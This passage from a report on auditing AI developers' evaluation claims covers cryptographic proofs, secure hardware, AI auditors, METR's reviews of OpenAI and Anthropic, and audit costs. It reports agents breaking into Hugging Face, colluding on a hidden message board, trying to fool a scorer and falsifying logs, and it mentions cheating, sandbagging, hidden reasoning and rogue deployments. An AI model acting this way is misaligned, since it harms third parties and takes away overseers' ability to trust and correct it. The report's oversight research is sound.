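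The proof covers only what the parties can express as equations. Liang and colleagues support measures such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, or the difference between its scores for two groups. An agent's web searches, the software it runs and a human grader's judgment are not part of the model's computation, so the evaluator would have to trust the records of them or check them some other way.

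### Attested evaluations on secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer in which a program runs without the computer's owner being able to read or change its data. The hardware can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded, identified by a hash. This is called attestation, and it lets a distant party check the program before sending it anything secret. Scher and Thiergart propose TEEs for evaluations between countries that don't trust each other, but a company and an evaluator could use them as well. An attested check of the 70% claim might work like this:

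1. Both sides inspect the test program and agree on its hash.
2. The hardware attests that it has loaded this program.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the program records their hash.
4. The evaluator sends the encrypted tasks.
5. The program runs each task once, grades the output, and releases only the score and the hash of the weights, with a signature.
6. The evaluator compares that hash with an attested hash from the commercial product.

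The developer never sees the tasks, so it can't train its next model on them. This is an advantage over Liang and colleagues' protocol, which requires the evaluator to send the developer its test texts. The developer also doesn't have to compute a proof.

In return, both sides have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of these techniques to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A company is probably a less capable adversary. Scher and Thiergart also wrote that more physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace technology that isn't ready.

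### What a correct computation leaves open

Proofs and secure hardware can show that somebody carried out a specified computation. They help with some of the assumptions behind a random check but not with others:

| Assumption | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in the claim | Shows that the committed weights produced the result; the product needs a separate check | Shows which weights ran; the product must also run in attested hardware |
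| The model was frozen before the draw | Yes, if the commitment comes first | Yes, if the hardware fixes the weights' hash first |
| The record includes every run | No | Only for runs in that session |
| The model was well elicited and behaved normally | No | No |
| The tasks represent the capability | No | No, though it can keep them secret |

A proof can be valid even if the test it covers elicited the model's capabilities badly. Couteau and colleagues point out that it is very hard to turn proofs about an evaluation's computations into statistical guarantees about the model, because the choice of data, metric and settings can change the result. Scher and Thiergart, writing about secure hardware, think many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluation is so young. Liang and colleagues warn against reading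 their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or fitness for use.

### Asking questions about private files

Some of the remaining assumptions depend on how the developer carried out the test, and equations don't capture that well. An evaluator may want to know whether the grader counts unfinished runs as failures, or whether the scaffold gives the model hints. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a way to answer such questions without showing the evaluator the files. An AI auditor inside a TEE reads the developer's files and gives the evaluator very short answers. A session works like this:

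1. The developer signs a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions from the evaluator and 50 file requests by the auditor for each question.
2. The hardware attests to the auditor's software, which is public.
3. The developer hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the hashes, so it can't change a file during the session without detection.
4. The evaluator asks a question, and the auditor lists, searches and reads files to answer it. The developer and the auditor both keep a hash chain of their exchange.
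5. The auditor replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", with a signed certificate. It encrypts its full reasoning so that only the developer can read it.

The limit on questions protects the developer's secrets. Each answer is one of four options and reveals at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. But four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits, so the developer has to limit the number of sessions too. The time an answer takes could also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same amount of time but did not implement this.

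Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Another AI agent, acting for the evaluator, broke five broad questions into simpler ones, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

When Rowstron gave the evaluator's agent the wrong paper, the agent correctly concluded in all 21 cases that the code did not match it. The agent also found a real discrepancy in Rowstron's own project, where a draft of the paper described limits on questions that the code did not yet enforce.

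The answers about code quality were less stable. Three of the five questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Although the code was the same in both rounds, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed when the paper changed. Rowstron found that most of these 18 were borderline cases. Even so, an evaluator should ask about specific facts where possible and repeat the important questions.

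The experiment did not measure the overhead of secure hardware. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary feature, so he emulated the TEE and assumed it would add negligible time compared with the language model's delays. The model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on an outside company's servers, which therefore received parts of the files. A smaller model could run entirely inside the TEE, but it would probably answer less accurately. The developer's files may also contain text that influences the auditor's verdict. The system can't prevent this, but it keeps signed evidence of what the auditor read.

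To check the 70% claim, an evaluator could use such a session to ask about the grader, the scaffold and the stored transcripts without seeing any of them. But the auditor can read only the files on the developer's list, so it can't find a run the developer never recorded.

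## What evaluators have asked for and received from AI companies

AI companies and outside evaluators have so far used simpler methods than commitments, proofs or secure hardware. Nothing published about the cases below suggests that a developer locked its records against changes before an evaluator chose which ones to open. The clearest example of random sampling from stored records is a sample of 30 in an inquiry by METR, the non-profit that did most of this work. METR usually ran its own tests, asked questions and read what the company supplied.

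METR needs the companies' cooperation for most of its model evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

### GPT-4.5 and a week of access

In February 2025, OpenAI gave METR seven days of access to an early version of GPT-4.5, along with a subset of its internal test results and some help interpreting them. According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR ran quick experiments on its own tasks and found that the model performed between two earlier models, GPT-4o and o1, which was consistent with OpenAI's results. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 30 minutes.

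This check was loose, because a five-point error in one of OpenAI's scores would probably have left GPT-4.5 between the same two models. METR also used a scaffold optimised for o1, which may have lowered GPT-4.5's performance. But according to OpenAI's system card, the internal results made METR's own findings more robust. METR called verifying developers' results a promising direction. The system card included METR's findings, with a warning that tests of a finished model support only limited assurances about safety.

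### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR answers to a list of questions called an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident in its measurements of GPT-5's abilities and in an automated review of the model's reasoning. The review had found many cases of cheating, but it suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

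An evaluator can't get this kind of reassurance from more runs. For example, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence if the developer trained the model to hide suspicious thoughts, and usually only the developer knows whether it did. The checklist covers assumptions that random checks don't test, though it depends on the company's honesty.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report before METR published it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explains that it reviews and approves outside assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract extracts it includes there treat the evaluator's results and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information. Readers of an approved report can't tell whether OpenAI has ever withheld approval from another one.

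### Reviewing a method instead of repeating it

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, to test whether a malicious user could make them dangerously skilled in biology or cyberattacks. Few outsiders have the equipment or expertise to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review the work instead. It gave them details of the fine-tuning and records of test runs over several weeks. METR was one of the reviewers, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications.

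OpenAI changed the fine-tuning procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Like a method document, such a review can expose weak elicitation, but it gives less protection against false results unless the reviewers can choose which records to read.

### One report on four companies

In early 2026, METR moved from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the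 models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Task scores alone could not support that conclusion, so METR had to combine its own tests with the companies' accounts of their safeguards, which it had fewer ways to verify.

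METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company joined and then withdrew because it disliked what METR found, which is the same problem they face when a developer drops failed runs from its table.

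METR is unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its report. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but if the report doesn't criticize a company, that is weak evidence that the company did nothing to deserve criticism.

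### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days and addressed seven agreed questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their answers.

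OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. It also provided roughly $400,000 worth of free model use to help analyse them. The researchers concluded from this material that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

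The researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first private report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days to address their questions. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI brought them back again and gave them a broader set of transcripts. During that visit, they also learned that they had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the messages. If OpenAI had shared data only once, the report would have relied on incomplete data and repeated the misunderstanding.

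The researchers drew 30 agents' transcripts at random and found that nine of the agents (30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 49%) had at some point received work that traced back to one leading agent. The sample is large enough to show that this agent's influence was widespread, but too small to measure it precisely. The estimate covers only the transcripts OpenAI supplied. METR says that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

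In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully falsified entries to make it look as though they had run a different command. The falsification METR saw was small in scale, but cut-and-choose doesn't address it, because a commitment neither prevents nor reveals falsification during the run. An evaluator would also need a log that the agent can't alter.

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that the public version mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting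 decisions.

The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. These omissions matter because METR wants independent investigators to find causes as well as facts. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that they examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

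### A conclusion based on 16 opinions

An evaluator can rerun a programming task but not a company's judgment that its model is too weak to automate research. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments about the risks its models pose. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

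Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster research. METR could also draw on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages missing from the public report.

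METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Somebody who thought the chance was 40% and somebody who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer.
- Five people first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them, and it reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question.
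- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think it pressed them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a level of danger in or out, and a table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and let researchers address questions that are hard to study in other ways.

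Better questions would help more than a larger sample. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all had said no, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than 17% of its staff disagreed. But this would still measure only staff opinion, which could be wrong. Finding the counting error didn't require random sampling either, because an evaluator can read all 16 responses.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but did not think the report's evidence established it. METR relied instead on its own tests of Claude models and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. It asked Anthropic for a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking Anthropic's research spending and the efficiency of its algorithms, which might reveal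 faster progress earlier.

The review took about seven weeks, from the first documents to the final versions. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication, but it made no redactions. METR (2026) published both its original review, which it recommends to readers, and an updated one written in anticipation of Anthropic's correction of the missing answer.

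### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, again rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because even its best task-based tests had stopped being informative. Anthropic had also set a threshold for taking stronger precautions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, this meant AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

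METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR also read a private version of the risk report, which was less certain than the public one. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

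In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, giving a personal reading of her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. Her comment is reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

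The answer depends heavily on what one measures. These are the main estimates of the speed-up:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators, as METR calculated it from the private report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's published figure with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate from Anthropic's test scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
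| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity gain | About 12 times |

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls of employees and was twice what they had reported a few months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives it as an average for users of the best internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

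METR itself concluded that the speed-up was a factor of about 2 on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of this to AI. An evaluator could confirm the test scores by rerunning a random sample of tasks on the older and newer models. That would not reduce the larger uncertainty, because reasonable analyses of the same scores gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the 80% is a judgment about causes.

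Readers outside Anthropic can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

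Anthropic could still have published a hash of the full evidence, so that another evaluator could later be sure of examining the same files.

METR now asks developers for broader access of this sort. It proposes to study companies' internal incidents, whether training may hide evidence of worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI speeds up research. In its report on the four companies, it also called for clearer standards on what a company must disclose to the assessor and the public.

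### How to check that Claude leads 26% of the work

Anthropic published another measure of automated research in September 2026. On its index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude works under human supervision even on those tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

Nobody can repeat six months of research to check the index, but somebody else can rate the work again. An evaluator could do it like this:

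1. The two sides write down what "leads" means and how much each task counts towards the total.
2. Anthropic commits to its log of tasks, with the record of who did what and the model's rating for each.
3. The evaluator draws tasks at random, and Anthropic opens their records.
4. People who know the field rate those tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

Because honest raters will disagree about some tasks, the evaluator should compare averages. If every task counts equally, 300 human ratings would measure the share to within about 5 points, and about 1,180 to within 2.5 points.

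The evaluator needs fewer human ratings if it also uses the model's ratings. It would correct the published 26% by the average difference between the human and model ratings on the sampled tasks. If people and the model disagree on 10% of tasks, and the model has rated every task in the log, about 615 human ratings are enough for a margin of 2.5 points. A much smaller sample would be enough to confirm that the share had risen substantially. Among 20 sampled tasks, Claude would be expected to have led about five if the true share is 26%, and probably none if it is 1%.

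To check the growth since February, the raters should receive tasks from both months in mixed order, so that any change in their standards over time affects both months equally.

The result still depends on what Anthropic logs. Suppose Claude led 260 of 1,000 logged tasks, but people did another 300 unlogged tasks in conversations and on whiteboards. Claude's real share would be 20% rather than 26%, and the evaluator couldn't discover this by sampling the log. They would need another source, such as interviews with randomly selected researchers about what they did in a given week.

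### What OpenAI wants from outside evaluations

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says each evaluation report should state which of three kinds of claim it tests: what a model can do with strong elicitation, how models compare under the same conditions, or how well safeguards resist attack. The report should also describe the exact system, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

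Two examples in the playbook show how much such details can matter. The UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget in a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score was a lower bound. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed successes that came from cheating.

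OpenAI also wants evaluators to look for cheating, refusals, memorised answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. It has made reasoning traces available for this since GPT-5. The traces were useful when Apollo Research, another testing group, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might stop its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

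This advice is sound for evaluators who run their own tests but much less helpful to those who want to check the developer's results. The playbook doesn't propose that developers commit to their records or let evaluators choose some at random. OpenAI did say that confirming a developer's claims is the right approach when outsiders can't run the test themselves, as with gpt-oss, and that it hoped to extend this approach. Opening randomly chosen records would suit such reviews well, since the developer has already made the runs.

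### Embedded evaluators and duties in law

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic began well before the commitment and were separate from it, according to McCandlish, who considered the assessment a good illustration of why embedded evaluators are useful.

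An evaluator that is present throughout could, unlike a visiting one, register tests before they start and keep its own list of runs. This would make it much harder for the developer to leave out failures. The evaluator would need access to the systems that launch the runs, which working on site doesn't guarantee, and the right to report what it found. METR's experience suggests that a group that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its criticism without being asked.

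Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The accord provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers. The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers would be enough to obtain fresh runs to check the 70% claim, even if the developer objected.

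California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to use any. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so a false answer on an assurance checklist could have legal consequences if the developer repeated it in public.

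## What an audit costs and what limits it

Opening a stored record costs an evaluator a few minutes of staff time. Grading an output again costs whatever the grader charges, and repeating a run costs computing time. If the evaluator opens a records at a price of A each, regrades b outputs at B each and repeats r runs at R each, the audit costs

C = F + aA + bB + rR

F covers fixed costs, such as negotiating access and learning how the developer's test works. Every repeated run also produces an output to grade, so b is at least r. The developer pays for its own runs separately.

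### The claim of 70% at $300 a run

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much very demanding runs can cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Testing GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, close to the maximum, because all but two attempts ran out of budget.

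At $300 a run, the 119 rechecks in the simple spot check cost $35,700, and the 2,952 runs of an evaluator working alone cost $885,600. Most tests are much cheaper. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the fees for hundreds of agent tests on a public leaderboard, where the price of one task from SWE-bench Verified ranged from $0.08 to $32. These prices give the following bills:

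| Test | Price per run | 119 rechecks | 2,952 runs without help | The developer's 11,805 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests), median | $0.18 | $21 | $531 | $2,125 |
| SWE-bench Verified, median | $3.26 | $388 | $9,624 | $38,484 |
| SWE-bench Verified, most expensive agent | $32 | $3,808 | $94,464 | $377,760 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, full budget | $300 | $35,700 | $885,600 | $3,541,500 |

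At $3.26 a run, the developer's help saves the evaluator about $9,200, and the two sides could easily spend that much agreeing on the procedure. At $300 a run, it saves about $850,000. Even in the fairer comparison, 146 rechecks at $300 each cost $43,800, while 1,130 runs cost $339,000. The protocol is therefore worthwhile mainly for long agent runs, or for short ones that an expert has to grade.

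With the developer's help, an audit costs the two sides a total of about $3.6 million at $300 a run, four times what the evaluator would spend alone. If five or more evaluators share one public set of generated tasks, the total is lower than the cost of separate audits.

### Reading a transcript instead of repeating the run

An evaluator can sometimes save money by reading the developer's transcript instead of repeating the run. If a specialist charges $100 an hour, reading is cheaper than a $300 run as long as it takes less than three hours. For a $3.26 run, reading would have to take less than about two minutes, so the evaluator should repeat the run. Reading 119 transcripts at an hour each would cost $11,900, compared with $35,700 to repeat the runs at $300 each. Using AI to read them isn't necessarily cheap, since OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model use for the Hugging Face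 inquiry.

A forged transcript can look convincing, so a reader can miss that the model didn't succeed on its own. Rerunning the task tests whether the model can do it, though a single failure is weak evidence that it can't. In further attempts by Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three attempts each. The budgets and set-ups varied, which may explain some of the difference.

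A reader may also notice when a model has tricked the grader, whereas the same trick may work again in a rerun. An evaluator could therefore read all 119 transcripts and repeat 20 of the runs, for $17,900. Suppose 2.5% of the results are false, the smallest share that would let a false claim pass in the simple protocol. The evaluator catches the developer 95% of the time if the reader recognises every false result, but only 40% of the time, through the 20 reruns, if reading reveals none of them.

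### Running fewer tasks or shorter ones

Running a fifth of a benchmark costs about a fifth as much as running all of it. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses ten agent benchmarks to compare fourteen methods of choosing which tasks to keep. One method cut the cost of testing GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47. Almost any fifth of the tasks would have saved a similar amount, so the choice of method matters mainly for accuracy. Methods adapted from conventional software testing gave better estimates of the success rate on the full benchmark, while asking a language model to judge difficulty found failures sooner.

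Ndzomga's results are a reason for caution about using such selections in an audit. He kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the agents' ranking well. Predictions of their scores were less reliable. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the best methods he tried fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents used a scaffold absent from the earlier data. A small selection may therefore be enough to check that one model beats another, but it may be less reliable for checking the claim of 70%, which is about an absolute score, especially since a new model often comes with a new scaffold.

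*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by stopping a run once software can predict its outcome. The savings could be large, since one pass over the SWE-bench Multimodal benchmark can cost more than $2,200. But the simple spot check rejects a claim after one mismatch, so one wrong prediction could cause an honest developer to fail. Early stopping is better suited to a developer's routine testing.

### How much computing each run may use

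An evaluator might also save money by giving the model less compute per run, but this changes the measurement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on seven benchmarks with up to 12 models, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets.

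McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the experiment told them whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions improved performance on all five benchmarks where they studied this. A claim of 70% is therefore incomplete without the token budget, the number of submissions and the feedback the model received.

*More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the token budget on tests of hacking skill from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. These horizons are for an 80% success rate, whereas METR's are for 50%. If the price is proportional to the number of tokens, the larger budget costs 20 times as much, so a $15 run becomes a $300 run.

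In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If that number is five, an evaluator that halves the developer's budget to save money will measure 65% for a model that solves 70% with the full budget, and will reject a true claim.

Claims that a model can't do something take more computing to check than claims that it can. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator has found only a lower bound, and each further gain of the same size takes twice as much computing as the last. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Extra computing doesn't help on every test. For example, every model stopped improving within the usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

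### Too few long tasks

Even an evaluator with unlimited money may not have enough tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. With five randomly chosen tasks, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of about 61 percentage points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Repeating the tasks doesn't solve the problem, because runs of the same task are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, 1,000 runs of these five tasks give only about as much information as 10 independent runs.

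The human times are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had measured human times for only five of them. These are a different five from the 16-hour tasks. Having one person complete each of 2,952 tasks of 16 hours would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. A contributor to a forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, thinks METR may be unable to tell whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours, although other measures of its ability may still work.

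FrontierMath Erdős has the same limitation. Its 68 problems are too few for even 119 different rechecks, so the example above uses only their price. The catalogue the problems came from listed 652 unsolved problems, still far below 2,952. The supply also shrinks as people and AI systems solve the problems and publish the answers. By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved. No model it had tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but later models will.

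### Expert graders

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, needs no human graders because it requires proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called Comparator checks that a submission proves exactly the right statement, uses only permitted assumptions and contains no invalid logical steps. An evaluator can use it to regrade every claimed success at almost no cost, although a valid proof does not show which model wrote it.

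Human experts grade the submissions in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematicians' own research questions. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At the same workload, 119 submissions would need about 92 referees. If each review cost $1,000, two reviews for each of the 119 submissions would cost $238,000, nearly seven times as much as the runs at $300 each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers also need new reviews for every system they test.

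Automatic grading adds a different difficulty because the model must write its argument in Lean. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI model's written proof resolving one of Erdős's problems was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model might find a correct argument and still fail the test because it can't write the argument in Lean within the budget. This cheaper form of grading therefore tests a narrower claim than "the model can solve this problem".

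### Time and staff before a release

The time before a model's release can also be too short for an audit. If each Erdős run takes the full 72 hours and the developer lets the evaluator make ten runs at once, 119 rechecks take 36 days. This is longer than the 20-business-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside tests, and much longer than the week METR had with GPT-4.5. At the same rate, an evaluator working alone would need almost two and a half years for its 2,952 runs. With 119 runs at once, the rechecks would take only three days, so permission to make many runs in parallel can help more than a larger budget. The developer must also finish its own 11,805 runs before the rechecks start, and finishing them in 36 days would require making about a thousand at a time.

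Qualified staff are also scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialised groups employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

Some of these people can't see a developer's secrets. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from reading certain files, and a developer may worry about an auditor who also works for its competitors. Many experts own shares in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they audit, while subcontractors should disclose theirs. They also recommend "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which a few people see confidential material but stay out of decisions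 where it could create a conflict of interest. New hires who still need training and clearance don't help immediately.

### How much checking is enough to deter cheating

An evaluator with little time or money may be able to deter false claims without catching most of them. Suppose a false claim gains the developer G if nobody detects it, and exposure costs the developer P. If the evaluator detects it with probability d, the developer's average gain from cheating is

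(1 − d)G − dP

Suppose a developer gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if it is caught. If the audit detects cheating with probability d, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dP, which is zero when d = G/(G + P) and negative when d is higher. When P is nine times G, this threshold is 10%. If 5% of the records are false, opening three at random detects the cheating about 14% of the time, which is above the threshold, whereas 95% detection requires opening 59. If the evaluator repeats the run for every record it opens, at $300 a run, opening three records instead of 59 lowers the cost from $17,700 to $900.

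The calculation depends on how the gain grows with the number of falsified records. If falsifying 1% of the records brings a fifth of the gain from falsifying 5%, and the penalty stays the same, opening three records is still enough to deter the smaller fraud. But a developer that is one pass short of a required score could get the whole benefit from a single false record. An auditor who opened three of 1,000 records would find it only 0.3% of the time.

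Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A developer whose faulty grader produced 50 false passes doesn't know about them, and an audit with three openings would miss all of them about 86% of the time.

The formula compares only the developer's gains and losses. If a company falsely claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the harm to others could far exceed both what the company gains and what any court could make it pay. A 10% chance of detection might make the lie unprofitable, but a company that told it anyway would go undetected nine times in ten. A company near bankruptcy might take that risk because it has little to lose. For such claims, the evaluator should base the detection probability on the possible harm.

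Deterrence also fails when nobody enforces the penalty. If P is zero, the formula requires a detection probability of 100%. If P is nine times G but the developer expects it to be enforced in only one case out of ten, the required detection probability rises from 10% to 53%, which takes 15 openings instead of three. Under a voluntary agreement, the main penalty may be damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to predict.

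### The four AI Assurance Levels

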